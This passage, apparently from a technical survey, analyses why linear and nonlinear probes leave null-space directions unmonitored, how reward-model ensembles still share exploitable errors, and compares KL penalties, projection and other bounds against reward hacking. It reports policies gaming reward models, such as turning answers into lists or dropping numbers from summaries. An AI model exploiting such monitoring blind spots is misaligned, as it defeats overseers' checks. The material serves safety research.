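Each linear probe removes at most one dimension from the null space, but a few well-chosen probes can still detect every change that affects a given behaviour. Suppose the behaviour depends on 10 weighted sums of the activation. The rows of a matrix B contain the weights of these sums, and the rows of W contain the probes' weights. A change v alters the behaviour without affecting any probe if Bv ≠ 0 and Wv = 0. No such change exists exactly when every row of B is a linear combination of the rows of W.

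Ten probes can meet this condition if their weights span the rows of B. Randomly chosen probes almost never meet it until there are 4,096 of them, one for each dimension. Even registering 90% of the squared length of a change takes 3,687 random probes on average.

Real concepts are concentrated in few enough directions that monitoring them with a small number of probes is plausible. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing one well-chosen direction reduced the separation between examples with and without a concept by 66.3% on average, over 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing a random direction reduced it by about 1/d. But about a third of the separation remained after the well-chosen direction was removed, and training can change B, as the return of misalignment in BLOCK-EM suggests.

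A nonlinear probe with one output is still insensitive to small changes in d − 1 dimensions at any activation. These dimensions differ between activations, so the probe is more likely than a linear one to detect a shift common to all texts. But fixed nonlinear probes failed along with linear ones in the harmfulness experiments.

Updating the probes during training worked better there, but it needs labelled examples throughout and covers only the concepts they label. Refitting a concept eraser has the same limits. A frozen reader, like the one Prasad and colleagues used, removes the reward for changing the encoding but not the reward for text that exploits the probe's errors. Editing a reward head, as HARVE does, doesn't shrink the head's null space.

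### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the mean, or the mean minus the standard deviation. If the members are linear heads on the same network, the mean of their scores is also a linear head, whose weights are the average of theirs. Its null space still has d − 1 dimensions unless the average is zero.

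Penalizing disagreement between heads does more. In the legal example, suppose two heads have weights (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0) for soundness, citations and caveats. Their mean is (1, 0, 0), and their scores differ by four points for each citation. The penalty therefore discourages extra citations, but it doesn't discourage dropping caveats, because both heads give caveats zero weight. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate LoRA adapters, which let each member change the shared network differently, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

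Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so they penalized the squared sum of the two scores in each pair to make the models' scores comparable.

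On ordinary test data, all 25 models were about equally accurate. On selected responses they disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different runs chose different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. Models from the same run gave overly high scores to each other's choices, so a second model from that run is a poor check on the first.

The table gives the share of summaries, chosen with the largest reward models, that a bigger reward model preferred to the starting model's.

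| Reward models | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Reinforcement learning gave a similar ranking. The bigger model's score fell during over-optimization most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

Even in these ensembles, the members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual consistency, they got shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest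 that optimization carries the policy far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Different seeds make the members' random errors independent, but the members still share preference data and an architecture.

### The cost of a tight bound

Limiting movement equally in all directions tends to restrict useful learning as well as harmful learning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied traits that spread beyond the fine-tuning domain. Low-rank updates and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the spread, but mostly by making the model learn less.

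Limiting how far the policy moves can even remove a benefit of training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training reduced reward hacking on its own. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back towards a starting model that hacked more.

Targeted bounds interfere less with learning if their targets are right. Projecting gradients onto ten trusted directions works only if the clean examples can be used to identify the directions needed for the task, since ten random directions in a 2,048-dimensional output would keep only 0.5% of a gradient's squared length on average. Blocking 20 features barely slowed learning but left movement in the rest of the space unrestricted. The table compares the methods on this trade-off.

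| Method | What it limits | What it leaves free | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Probabilities of responses | Activations; likely responses with wrong scores | Can block unusual tasks |
| Prompt KL penalty | Predictions on the prompt | Responses; activations that don't affect those predictions | Tested on three tasks |
| LDIFS | Movement of activations in all directions | Short but influential changes | No effect at the strength tested |
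| AdvPO | Average movement beyond the preference data | Null directions that the data covers; opposite shifts | Needs good reference responses |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | Unusual positions in a compressed space | Whatever the compression discards | Needs a special reward model |
| Trusted-direction projection | Output directions of weight updates | All movement within the trusted directions | Needs clean examples |
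| CAFT and BLOCK-EM | Chosen concepts | Other encodings of the same behaviour | Needs interpretable features |
| More probes | Directions that the probes span | The remaining d − k dimensions | Choice matters more than number |
| Refitted probes | Current encoding of labelled concepts | Concepts without labels | Needs labels during training |
| Frozen reader | Reward from a changed encoding | Changes in text that the probe misses | Needs a second copy of the model |
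| Reward-model ensemble | Responses on which members disagree | Errors that all members share | Works best with separate pretraining |
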